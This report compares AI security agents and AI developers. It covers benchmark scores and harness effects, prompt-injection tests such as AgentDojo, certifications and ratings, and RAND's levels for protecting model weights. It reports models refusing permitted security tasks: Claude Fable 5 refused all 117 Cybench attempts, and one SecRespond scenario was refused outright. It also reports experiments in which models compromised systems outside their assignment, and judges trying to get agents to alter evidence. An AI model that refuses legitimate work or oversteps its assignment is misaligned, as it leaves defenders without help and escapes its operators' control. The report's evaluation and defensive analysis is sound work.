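*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested more recent models in July 2026, all in the same harness. The test used 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack, taken from Boss of the SOC, a public competition run by the log-software company Splunk. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4%.

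Ranked by correct answers instead, Sol comes first with 97.8% and Opus 4.8 second with 96.8%. Each model made 93 attempts, three per question, so Sol led by one correct answer. Point scores differ from the share of correct answers because some questions are worth more and because a model loses points for hints it receives after a wrong answer. Neither ranking is a good reason to choose one of these models over the other.

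Some of the answers may also have come from the models' training data. The competition data has been public since 2017, and some models still answered a substantial share of the questions correctly when Kassianik and colleagues took away their tools. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test material or discussions of it. It affects comparisons because some models have memorized more of this material than others. One remedy would be to rank the models only on questions that none of them can answer without the logs, although that might leave too few questions.

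The gap between 94% here and under 5% in the Cyber Defense Benchmark is probably due more to the tasks than to the models. For 23 of the 31 competition questions, the agent received background from earlier questions, while a threat hunter starts with no question. A vendor that advertises one of these results should therefore say which task it was for.

A test also stops being useful when the best models all score close to the maximum, which researchers call saturation. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, saturated the UK AI Security Institute's tests of attacking skill. Even a new test may not stay useful for long. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) presents a reverse-engineering benchmark that avoids material the models could have seen. Across its sets of results, GPT-5.6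 Sol succeeded in 44–64% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 83–91%. Given four attempts at each problem, Astra solved every problem in several of the sets.

A model can also score low because it refuses the tasks. On Cybench, a set of offensive hacking challenges, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts. Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 94.1%. Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures but say that Fable's result reflects its safety filter, not its ability.

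*SecRespond* (2026), a test of incident response, left a refused scenario out of a model's average. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten scenarios, so its score of 79.0 on one of the two measures is an average of the other nine. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 78.2 on all ten. If the refused scenario counted as zero, Opus 4.7 would score 71.1, below Opus 4.6. A buyer should probably count it as zero, because a responder whose agent refuses to help during an incident has to do the work alone. But some developers relax their filters for approved customers, so the buyer should test with the kind of account it will have.

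| Benchmark | Who built it | Does the builder sell security products? | Format | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval | Meta and CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike does | Multiple-choice questions on malware records and threat reports | 34% and 53% (2025) |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Mostly Microsoft staff | Yes | 589 questions that require searching logs | 0.606, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Simbian | Yes | Finding malicious events with no hints | 4.49% of events, Claude Opus 4.6 |
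| Boss of the SOC, version 1 | Splunk; Kassianik and colleagues built the AI test | Splunk does | 31 linked questions on two incidents | 93.9% of points, Claude Opus 4.8 |

### How much the harness changes the score

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compared agent designs using the same model, alerts and search tools. The model was GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and 225 of the 1,247 alerts came from attacks. The simplest of the five common designs tested first ran at most three searches before deciding. It did best, with an F1 of 0.744, but still dismissed 40% of the attacks.

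The more elaborate designs did worse, partly because the model was bad at checking itself. In one design, the model wrote questions to verify its own decision and then answered them. This corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong. The agents also tended to treat a search with no results as a sign that an alert was harmless, when they may have searched for the wrong thing.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a harness called AIDA to fix these problems. One agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first's private reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to an analyst. AIDA missed only 3% of the attacks and scored 0.958. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, scored 0.952 in the same harness, well above GPT-4.1's score in any of the five simpler designs. A vendor with a small model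 and a good harness could therefore beat a vendor with a stronger model and a simple harness.

The size of the improvement is less certain than these figures suggest. Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying the mistakes that other designs made on the same alerts, so this wasn't a held-out test. The attacks were also very uniform, with two web-server rules producing 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that flagged every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would score 0.989 without using any AI. The agents weren't given this pattern, so the test still shows that the harness matters, but AIDA might do much worse against other kinds of attack.

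Other tests had similar results. *CortexCTI* (2026) compares agents that search plain files of threat intelligence with agents that have purpose-built search tools. The tools raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 0.609 to 0.832 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.483 to 0.743, so the weaker model with the tools beat the stronger one without them. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents write rules for detecting attacks. Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM* reports that three files of written guidance closed a third of the gap between GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.

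Different instructions can change which model ranks first. With the basic instructions on ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4o scored 0.260, o3-mini 0.219 and GPT-4o-mini 0.165. When Wu and colleagues added advice to use the alert tables as a guide, GPT-4o-mini rose from last to first with 0.290, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.273 and o3-mini at 0.259. In the reverse-engineering benchmark, adding one sentence about how the malware clean-up task was graded raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 76.3% to 82.1%, but Mythos 5.1's only from 53.3% to 53.9%.

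A harness can also give a model help that it won't have in real work. GPT-4o scored 0.563 on ExCyTIn-Bench when it could make up to three attempts at each question and reflect on its failures, close to the 0.582 that the much newer GPT-5.1 scored in a single attempt. But GPT-4o's retries depended on being told whether its answer was right, and nobody can tell an agent that during a real investigation.

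*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that a benchmark report should identify both the model and the harness configuration. This would let a buyer check whether two scores come from similar set-ups. Vendors may resist publishing the configuration because the harness is often the part they built themselves. They could instead show it to the benchmark's operator, which could publish the limits on searches, attempts and spending.

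### Find Evil! and the testing of whole harnesses

In 2026 SANS ran a competition called Find Evil! for AI agents that investigate hacked computers. SANS (2026) reports that 4,413 people registered, 291 teams submitted working code and 123 entries reached judging. Ninety practising incident responders completed 1,775 evaluations. Every team had to build on the same starter harness and run its agent on the same free workstation software, so the judges compared whole systems in one environment.

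The judges first ran the agents on real case data. They then attacked the agents' safeguards, for example by trying to make an agent alter the evidence it was investigating. SANS says that in the last round they reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen. A question-and-answer benchmark could easily miss the failures the second round looked for, because an agent might name the right attacker and still ruin the case by changing a file on the suspect's disk.

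Almost every entry blocked the attempts to alter evidence. SANS credits protections in the code, which hold regardless of the model's output. But the published results don't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, the software around it. An entry might have done well because its team chose a better model. SANS could test this by running each of the five winning harnesses with the same three models, which would take only 15 combinations.

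The ranking is also uncertain. The average judge did about 20 evaluations, so most judges saw only a fraction of the 123 entries. One judge called the third-placed entry the strongest they had reviewed, and another called the fourth-placed entry the best in the pool "by a meaningful margin". SANS says that documentation earned no credit in the first round, although its invitation for entries had listed documentation among the judging criteria. The builder of the second-placed agent belongs to one of SANS's programmes. All this makes the difference between second and fourth place hard to interpret, though it doesn't suggest that the winners are poor.

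The accuracy figures for individual winners can't be used to rank them because they come from different evidence, and the lowest could easily be the most impressive. When a judge ran the first-placed agent on a test disk, it identified 119 of 143 signs of compromise, or 83%. The fourth-placed agent found 98.6% of 552 attacks in a separate test. The fifth-placed agent got a perfect F1 score on a case with a public answer key, which its model may have seen in training.

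### What the Dropzone study can and can't compare

Many AI SOC products assist analysts, and testing the software alone doesn't show whether analysts work better with it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) studied this with Dropzone AI, which sells one such product. It randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts either with Dropzone or without AI. Those with Dropzone were 22% more accurate and 45% faster on an alert about cloud storage, and 29% more accurate and 61% faster on one about failed logins.

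Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a survey in which satisfied customers rate their own tools. It is unclear from the press release whether the accuracy gains are relative or in percentage points. The participants worked only on escalated alerts, which the report describes as cases "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding" (quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*, 2025). The study therefore doesn't show how often Dropzone would dismiss a real attack before escalation.

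Dropzone is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project. The Alliance says its own staff analysed the data and Dropzone had no influence on the content. Even so, a vendor is more likely to support a study it expects to do well in, and buyers may never hear of studies that other vendors decided against.

The study can't be used to rank vendors because it tested only one AI product. According to Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study First Proof of AI's Real Impact in the SOC*, the other group worked manually with Amazon's and Microsoft's security tools. A competitor's AI might have produced a bigger or smaller gain. If the competitor reported a 35% gain from its own study, that still wouldn't show which product was better, because its alerts might be easier or its manual group weaker.

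A fair comparison of AI products would randomly assign analysts to several products and give them all the same alerts. It would need many more analysts than a test of AI against no AI, because two good products probably differ less from each other than from no AI. If analysts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a five-point difference between two products with reasonable reliability takes about 250 analysts per product. That may be too expensive for any one vendor, but a group of large buyers could share the cost.

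### Comparing resistance to attack

An agent that investigates well may still be vulnerable to prompt injection. AgentDojo, a widely used test of this weakness, gives agents ordinary tasks in which some of the material they read contains instructions planted by an attacker. Testers measure how many tasks the agent completes, which they call utility, and how often the attack succeeds. They need both measures because an agent that refused every task would also never follow the planted instructions.

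*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) describes a method that adapts the harness to a particular model and type of work. On AgentDojo, its harness stopped every attack and completed 82.8% of jobs. An existing defence called CaMeL also stopped every attack, so the two would tie in a ranking based on attack success alone, but CaMeL completed only about half as many jobs.

These results also show why it is hard to rank developers by how well their models resist attack. The same fixed defence can stop one model from doing useful work and leave another at risk. If testers put every developer's model in one harness, the result may depend on which model the harness suits. If each developer supplies its own harness, the test compares whole systems rather than models alone. A buyer that wants a finished agent should prefer a test of whole systems, while a vendor choosing a model for its own harness should test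 the candidates in that harness.

The test set-up can also have a very large effect on other kinds of unsafe behaviour. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* reports preliminary OpenAI experiments on how often models compromised systems outside their assignment. With the harness and instructions OpenAI uses in production, the rate could be more than 100 times lower than in its research set-up. A developer could truthfully publish either figure, so its results can't be meaningfully compared with a competitor's until both say which set-up they used.

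A report that no attacks succeeded should state how many were tried. If an agent resists all of 300 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 similar emails might succeed ten times. Agents also score better on a fixed set of attacks as developers learn to block them. The harness in *EvoSafeHarness* remained effective on a second set of tasks that its search hadn't used, which is better evidence than its result on the first set. But a determined attacker would look for weaknesses in that particular harness, so buyers should ask whether the testers were allowed to adapt their attacks.

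### Keeping the answers secret

Held-out tests are the most direct answer to contamination, and they also limit the effects of Goodhart's law. In July 2026, NIST started a programme based on this principle, the AI Technology Evaluation. According to NIST (2026), it will test volunteers' models on blind data in a sequestered environment, which keeps the test data away from the developers. Every model will be scored on the same data with the same metrics, so that developers can see how their models compare.

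NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* doesn't yet cover computer security. It lists three initial tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The public safety task concerns events in video, according to NIST's *FAQs*. NIST plans to add more tasks, and alert triage would be a good candidate because it has fixed answers and NIST doesn't sell a competing product.

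Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop a vendor from entering several versions of its agent and publishing only the best score, much as it could shop around among assessors. To prevent this, the operator could limit the number of entries or publish every entry's score. Secrecy is harder to maintain when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the operator has to send the questions there. The operator would need a contract that forbids the developer from keeping them, and should probably replace some of the questions every year.

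### Which comparisons hold

Comparisons of models inside one harness apply to that harness and task. The results from Kassianik and colleagues are a reasonable starting point for a company building an agent with a similar design, if it ignores score differences of a few points and allows for the possibility that some answers were in the models' training data. They don't show which developer's model is best for security in general, because a different harness or even a changed paragraph of instructions could change the ranking.

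Comparisons of whole products in one environment are more useful to buyers, since a customer gets the model and the harness together. Find Evil! came closest to such a comparison, but its entrants were hackathon teams. None of the tests here ran two commercial AI SOC products on the same incidents, as MITRE and the testing company SE Labs have done with more conventional security products. If two vendors publish scores from different harnesses on different incidents, the scores don't support either kind of comparison, even if both vendors tested honestly.

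A large buyer could run the missing test itself. It could choose past alerts whose outcomes it knows, add staged attacks and give the same set to both products in the same week, with the same permissions and access to the same logs. If one product caught 90% of the attacks and the other 80%, the gap could be luck with 50 attacks, but with 200 the buyer could be fairly confident that the first product was better at catching those kinds of attack.

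## What audits, certificates and outside ratings add

Few buyers can stage attacks on two products and compare the results, so most rely on somebody else's check. The cheapest check is a questionnaire the vendor fills in about itself. In an audit, an outside assessor looks for evidence that the vendor's answers are true. In a technical test, somebody attacks the product and records what happens. A vendor can pass an audit and still fail a technical test, because most audits cover how a company works rather than how its product behaves under attack.

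### What a vendor submits to STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI scheme covers questionnaires and audits. Vendors document the security of their AI services and the Alliance lists them in a public registry, according to its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. The scheme uses the AI Controls Matrix, the catalogue that accompanies the AISMM. The matrix has 243 controls, according to Coalfire's *AI Governance*.

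At Level 1, a vendor answers the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire about how its service implements these controls. No outsider audits the answers. The registry still helps buyers because every vendor has answered the same questions and customers can look up the answers there.

A vendor can earn an extra badge by submitting its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated scoring tool. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced it in June 2025 for its older cloud scheme and described it as a quality check that uses a language model. The tool can catch answers that are vague or don't address the control, but not well-written false ones, because it doesn't inspect the vendor's systems. The Cloud Security Alliance hopes the tool will eventually draw evidence directly from system settings and audit logs, which would make the badge much more informative.

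When the tool launched for cloud services, Alliance members could submit as often as they liked and non-members could resubmit ten times. Repeated attempts carry the same risk as shopping around for an assessor. If a mediocre questionnaire has a one-in-five chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 91% chance of passing at least once in eleven attempts. A limit of one attempt would be too harsh, because vendors can also use repeated attempts to find and fix gaps. The Alliance could instead publish the number of attempts next to the badge.

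Level 2 adds an outside auditor. It became available on 20 November 2025, and Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first to achieve it. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a vendor needed a certificate for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* now lists four routes: ISO/IEC 42001, the general security standard ISO/IEC 27001, both, or SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. Every route still requires an AI-CAIQ that has passed Valid-AI-ted.

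Two vendors with Level 2 badges may have had quite different audits, depending on the route and the date. Coalfire, which sells audits, describes Level 2 as an independent audit against all 243 controls. But in the version the Alliance described at launch, the auditor certified the management system, and a language model scored the answers about specific AI controls. The Alliance now says its ISO/IEC 42001 route shows that the additional controls are "implemented and assessed". A buyer should ask each vendor which of the 243 controls an auditor tested, and how.

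### Auditing a company and auditing an agent

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. An accredited certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. These certificates are fairly new in the United States, where the accreditation body ANAB approved its first certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba.

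An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mainly checks that the company has a sound process and follows it. The Cloud Security Alliance says the standard shows that "the management system exists", and recommends its own matrix for the controls. A company could carefully assess the risk of prompt injection, accept it, record the decision and keep its certificate.

The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk were early to post ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in its registry. Sierra and Zendesk both sell AI agents for customer service. A buyer choosing between them learns from the certificates that both have an audited management system, a reasonable requirement for a supplier. The certificates don't help the buyer decide which agent would be harder to trick into giving a stranger another customer's order history.

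AIUC-1, a standard written for AI agents, comes closer to answering that question. According to Sensiba, certification combines a governance review with technical evaluation and adversarial testing. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists the tests, which cover false statements by the agent, unsafe use of its tools and deliberate attacks. The company then fixes the weaknesses the testers found and receives a certificate, an audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website or sales material.

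Customers benefit from the fixes, but the badge doesn't show how much work the agent needed. One agent might resist every attack in the first round, while another passes only after its developer blocks the successful attacks one by one. The second agent may be much weaker against new attacks. The audit report could show the difference if it includes the first-round results, so a buyer should ask for it rather than rely on the badge.

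The audit firm Schellman, the first authorised to audit against AIUC-1, presents the standard as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman sells both audits, but it is probably right. A technical test shows whether the agent was safe enough when it was tested, and a good management system makes it more likely that the company will keep testing it after the auditor leaves.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and has a separate business offering insurance based on the standard. AIUC may want many companies to pass, as any certifier might, but it also has a reason to be strict if it has to pay when an insured agent causes a loss. Which incentive is stronger depends on how much it earns from certification and how much it could lose on insurance.

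| Evidence | What the vendor provides | Who checks it | What a buyer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI Level 1 | Answers to the AI-CAIQ | Nobody outside the company | Which safeguards the vendor says it has |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted | The same answers | A language model | Whether the answers are complete and relevant |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Scored answers and a certificate or SOC 2 report | An outside auditor and a language model | Depends on the route and what the auditor tested |
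| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, records and staff interviews | An accredited certification body | Whether the company manages its AI systematically |
| AIUC-1 | Evidence about one product, and access to test it | An authorised auditor | How the agent performed in tests, if the vendor shares the report |

### How two valid certificates can cover different systems

The applicant largely decides what the auditor looks at. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets the boundary of its management system, and the certificate states that boundary. An AIUC-1 audit begins by defining the product or agent to assess.

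Suppose Larkfield gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the office that builds its older alert-sorting software, while a rival gets one for its whole business. Both companies can truthfully advertise that they are certified. Larkfield then has its new agent audited under AIUC-1, but only in a version that can do nothing except read alerts. Most of its customers buy a version that can also disable employees' accounts, so a successful attack on it would do far more damage. Larkfield now has two valid certificates that don't cover the product most of its customers use.

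Two certificates may also be based on different editions of the same standard. AIUC-1 changes every quarter, so a certificate from January and one from November could be three updates apart.

Even a careful developer may test one version of a model and release another. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind reported very minor fine-tuning changes between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that it evaluated and the one it released. Changes this small may not matter, but a buyer can't judge that without knowing about them. A certificate for an AI product should therefore state the exact version it covers and which kinds of change require a new test.

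### Five levels for protecting model weights

Developers of the most capable models also have to stop thieves from copying them. A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's monitoring. RAND (2024) proposed five security levels, known as SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the kind of attacker that a system can probably stop:

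- SL1 stops amateurs and untargeted attacks. Its safeguards include multifactor authentication.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort. The developer keeps weights only on servers and not on employees' own devices.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights.
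- SL5 stops top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND generally placed a safeguard at the lowest security level (SL) where the attacker scored above 1 on the method that the safeguard blocks. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for states, so defences against them first appear at SL4 or SL5. Each level also requires all the safeguards from the levels below it.

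Defining levels by the attacker has an advantage over most maturity models, because a regulator who wants to protect a model from criminal gangs can ask for SL3 and know what result to expect. Checking whether a developer has reached a level is difficult. Auditors can't test the highest levels with a real attack by a foreign intelligence agency, so they would depend heavily on RAND's lists of safeguards, which RAND warns are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The top levels are also less certain because RAND's experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do.

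Even an accurate level doesn't guarantee safety over time. If a developer's defences stop 95% of attempts, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 64%.

The levels also cover only the theft of weights. RAND left out poisoned training data and any prompt injection that doesn't run code. A developer could therefore reach SL4 and still sell an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since added a separate set of five levels for protecting research ideas, which an employee can reveal in a short conversation. A developer that claims "level 3" should say which of the two scales it means.

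### The levels that developers set for themselves

Many developers publish a frontier safety policy, which describes the safeguards they will add as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies. Nearly all of them cover the security of model weights, but they don't share a scale for measuring it.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind recommends SL2 or slightly better for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. But it has adopted RAND's goals and principles without the specific measures, so Google DeepMind's SL3 could involve different safeguards from RAND's.

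Anthropic has its own scale. Its ASL-3 protections include measures against misuse as well as theft, so the 3 in ASL-3 doesn't correspond to the 3 in SL3. OpenAI requires security controls once a model reaches "High" capability. It may adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release, if it says so publicly and the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase. xAI describes its safeguards in general terms and doesn't link them to its risk thresholds.

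Most of these levels are also promises about future models. A developer that plans for SL4 hasn't necessarily reached SL3, and a developer with a weaker model may have good reason to stay at SL2. Comparing plans helps buyers and regulators judge ambition, but they also need to know what protection is in place now.

The sixth commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to protect their models against theft. Its first measure calls for each developer to name the attackers it intends to stop. The code also lists areas that every signatory must address, including insider threats and unreleased weights. It is closer to a common checklist than a common level of security, because two signatories could both comply while preparing for different attackers.

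Recent state laws in the US take a similar approach. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a definition of catastrophic risk, which includes an incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people. They require large developers to publish and follow a framework for reducing such risks. None of the provisions in the Future of Life Institute's comparison assigns developers a numbered security level. The federal government has a framework for evaluating what frontier models can do, but *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish it, so buyers can't use it as a standard.

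Outsiders can only estimate which level developers have reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. A speaker in the talk *Security* also gave an estimate, but noted that nobody states the level publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The group used the model but may not have copied its weights. RAND expects suppliers' security to match the developer's own at SL3, so a developer at that level should control contractors' access. A single incident can't establish Anthropic's level, but it is a reason to seek stronger evidence than estimates.

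### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known outside rating of AI developers. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June, and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then graded the domains in their areas of expertise, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

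| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

Small differences in this table mean little. OpenAI's score is 0.02 below the boundary for a C+, and the institute gives it a C+ in one place and a C in another. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't calculate the margin of error. But if four reviewers grade each domain, their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 (about two steps on the letter scale), and all errors are independent, the difference between two companies' overall scores has a standard error of about 0.2. The gap of 0.27 between OpenAI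 and Google DeepMind could then easily be due to chance, while the gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta probably isn't.

The index also measures very little of a company's security against theft. The institute acknowledges that it can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Control of access to models is one of three main parts of a single indicator, which is one of four in its domain. If every part had equal weight, access control would account for 1/72 of the overall score, and a company that improved it from an F to an A+ would gain 0.06 points. Some other indicators concern security, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws, but many cover matters like military contracts and protection for whistleblowers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores don't certify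 how safely a particular model performs.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' written policies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that also gave the Future of Life Institute the indicators and much of the evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks. The institute's panel did its own scoring, but high marks for a company's framework in both ratings are weaker confirmation than high marks from two separate investigations would be.

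Some newer ratings test the models themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and found that the cost of defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that shows large differences in how models behave as agents, with open models doing worst. For a company that wants to build on one of these models, such tests are more relevant than an overall grade for the developer.

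### When secrecy lowers a grade

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, as the theory of voluntary disclosure predicts. Answering may also raise a company's grade, because it gives reviewers more evidence and because taking part is itself an indicator. Both explanations are probably partly true. For the first time, xAI did not respond, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, but reviewers also criticised it for serious incidents, so its silence can't fully explain the fall.

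Companies have good reasons to keep some defences secret. For example, an attacker who knows which monitoring system a developer uses can practise against it. RAND accepts that security teams hold information they can't responsibly share, but argues that a company's private judgement isn't enough when a theft could harm the public. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a congressional subcommittee that companies need to know when security information they volunteer to the government might become public. Meserole leads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body through which six large companies privately share information about threats. This sharing can help the companies defend themselves, but buyers don't see the information.

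An outside rater often can't distinguish a company with secret defences from one with weak defences. *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarises a rating of sixteen companies' compliance with their voluntary commitments to the White House. The average score was 17% for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero, and 71% for sharing safety research. Sharing research leaves public evidence, but good security may not, so the eleven may include companies that protect their weights well as well as companies that protect them badly.

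A developer's silence about its defences is some evidence of poor security, but less than a score of zero implies. Suppose half of all developers protect their model weights well, and 60% of these refuse to discuss their defences, compared with 80% of the others. A developer that refuses would still have a 43% chance of protecting its weights well.

In its survey response, OpenAI volunteered that it pays outsiders who report flaws, has a policy for receiving such reports and funds research on protecting AI systems. These are good signs, and disclosing them doesn't help attackers, but many companies with quite different levels of protection could report the same. A more useful disclosure would state the RAND level that an outside assessor had confirmed, the systems assessed, the date and the assessor's name. Only the assessor would see the details of the defences.

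### Whether to publish the grades

Supporters of public grades argue that most people will never read nine companies' safety policies, and that a ranking puts pressure on those at the bottom. Meta published a more detailed framework in April 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth, though legal deadlines in Europe and the US were approaching and may have influenced it more than its previous grade did. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Public grades didn't prevent this, though supporters can reply that the index made the retreat much easier to see.

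Critics can also object that a single letter grade combines safety practices with political views. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company's position on this may matter a great deal for humanity's future, but it doesn't help a bank decide whether a supplier will protect its data. The institute can reply that it publishes a grade for each domain and all its evidence, so the bank can use what it needs and ignore the rest. This is a good answer for readers who open the full document, but many will see only the overall grade in a headline.

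The choice of indicators can also favour companies from some countries. The *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledges that it scored norms of self-governance and information-sharing that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The 2026 edition gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. The summary helps them interpret a missing policy, but it doesn't show how well a company protects its models if it hasn't disclosed its practices.

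Publishing security grades could help attackers choose the weakest target. This is less of a concern for the present index, whose evidence is mostly public, than for a grade based on confidential audits. If an assessor announced that one developer had reached only SL2, criminal syndicates would know where to try first. But keeping the grade secret would leave customers exposed without their knowledge and remove much of the pressure to improve. The assessor could give the developer a fixed period, perhaps six months, to fix the problems before publication, much as security researchers do with software flaws.

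Raters could also stop treating missing evidence as failure. They could publish one grade for how much a company discloses and another for the security an outsider has verified, with "not verified" as a possible result. Weak companies would probably prefer "not verified" to an F, so this would work only if large customers or regulators refused to accept that result for long.

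## Whether security scores track breaches and insurance claims

Even an accurate security score can be a poor predictor of whether a firm will have a breach. Researchers can test this by recording firms' scores at the start of a year and counting their breaches or insurance claims at the end. For ordinary security, insurers and rating companies have years of such data. Low-scoring firms have more incidents, but a firm's size often predicts incidents better than its score does.

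### What it means for a score to predict a breach

A security score can be useful even if it can't predict which firms will have a breach. Suppose 5% of 3,000 firms have a breach in a year, and the half with low scores have breaches at twice the rate of the half with high scores. Then 100 of the 1,500 low scorers (6.7%) and 50 of the 1,500 high scorers (3.3%) have a breach. So 93% of low scorers have no breach that year, and a third of the firms with breaches had high scores.

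A buyer who picks a high-scoring vendor over a low-scoring one halves the risk of a vendor breach, which is worth doing if the two are otherwise equal. But in about 90% of such pairs neither vendor has a breach in a given year, and in 3% only the high scorer does. A breach at one high-scoring vendor is therefore weak evidence against a benchmark.

Researchers often summarise a forecast by its area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen firm with a breach had a worse score than a randomly chosen firm without one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect forecast gives 100%. In the example, the AUC is only 59%, even though low scorers face double the risk.

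A factor can help predict cyber risk without causing it. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) finds that several measures taken from a firm's customer reviews help predict its cyber risk. Firms with good reviews may be better run, but a vendor wouldn't become more secure by asking customers for higher ratings. An insurer can still use the reviews to set prices, as long as firms don't start collecting good reviews to get cheaper cover.

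### Ratings made from outside the firm

Companies like Bitsight rate a firm's security based on what outsiders can observe, such as how quickly it updates its software and whether its computers send spam. Bitsight's ratings run from 300 to 820, and higher is better.

*Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (Hu, Levi and colleagues, 2022) tested how much Bitsight's security ratings add to what an insurer already knows. It covered 38,345 firms in health care, retail, and oil and gas, of which 3.3% had a known breach within three years. A model that used only each firm's sector and number of employees had an AUC of 76.5%. Adding the Bitsight ratings raised it to 77.8%. The improvement is small but probably real, since the confidence intervals don't overlap. Adding features of the firm's suppliers, such as how many it had, raised the AUC by 2.3% over a model limited to the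 firm's own features.

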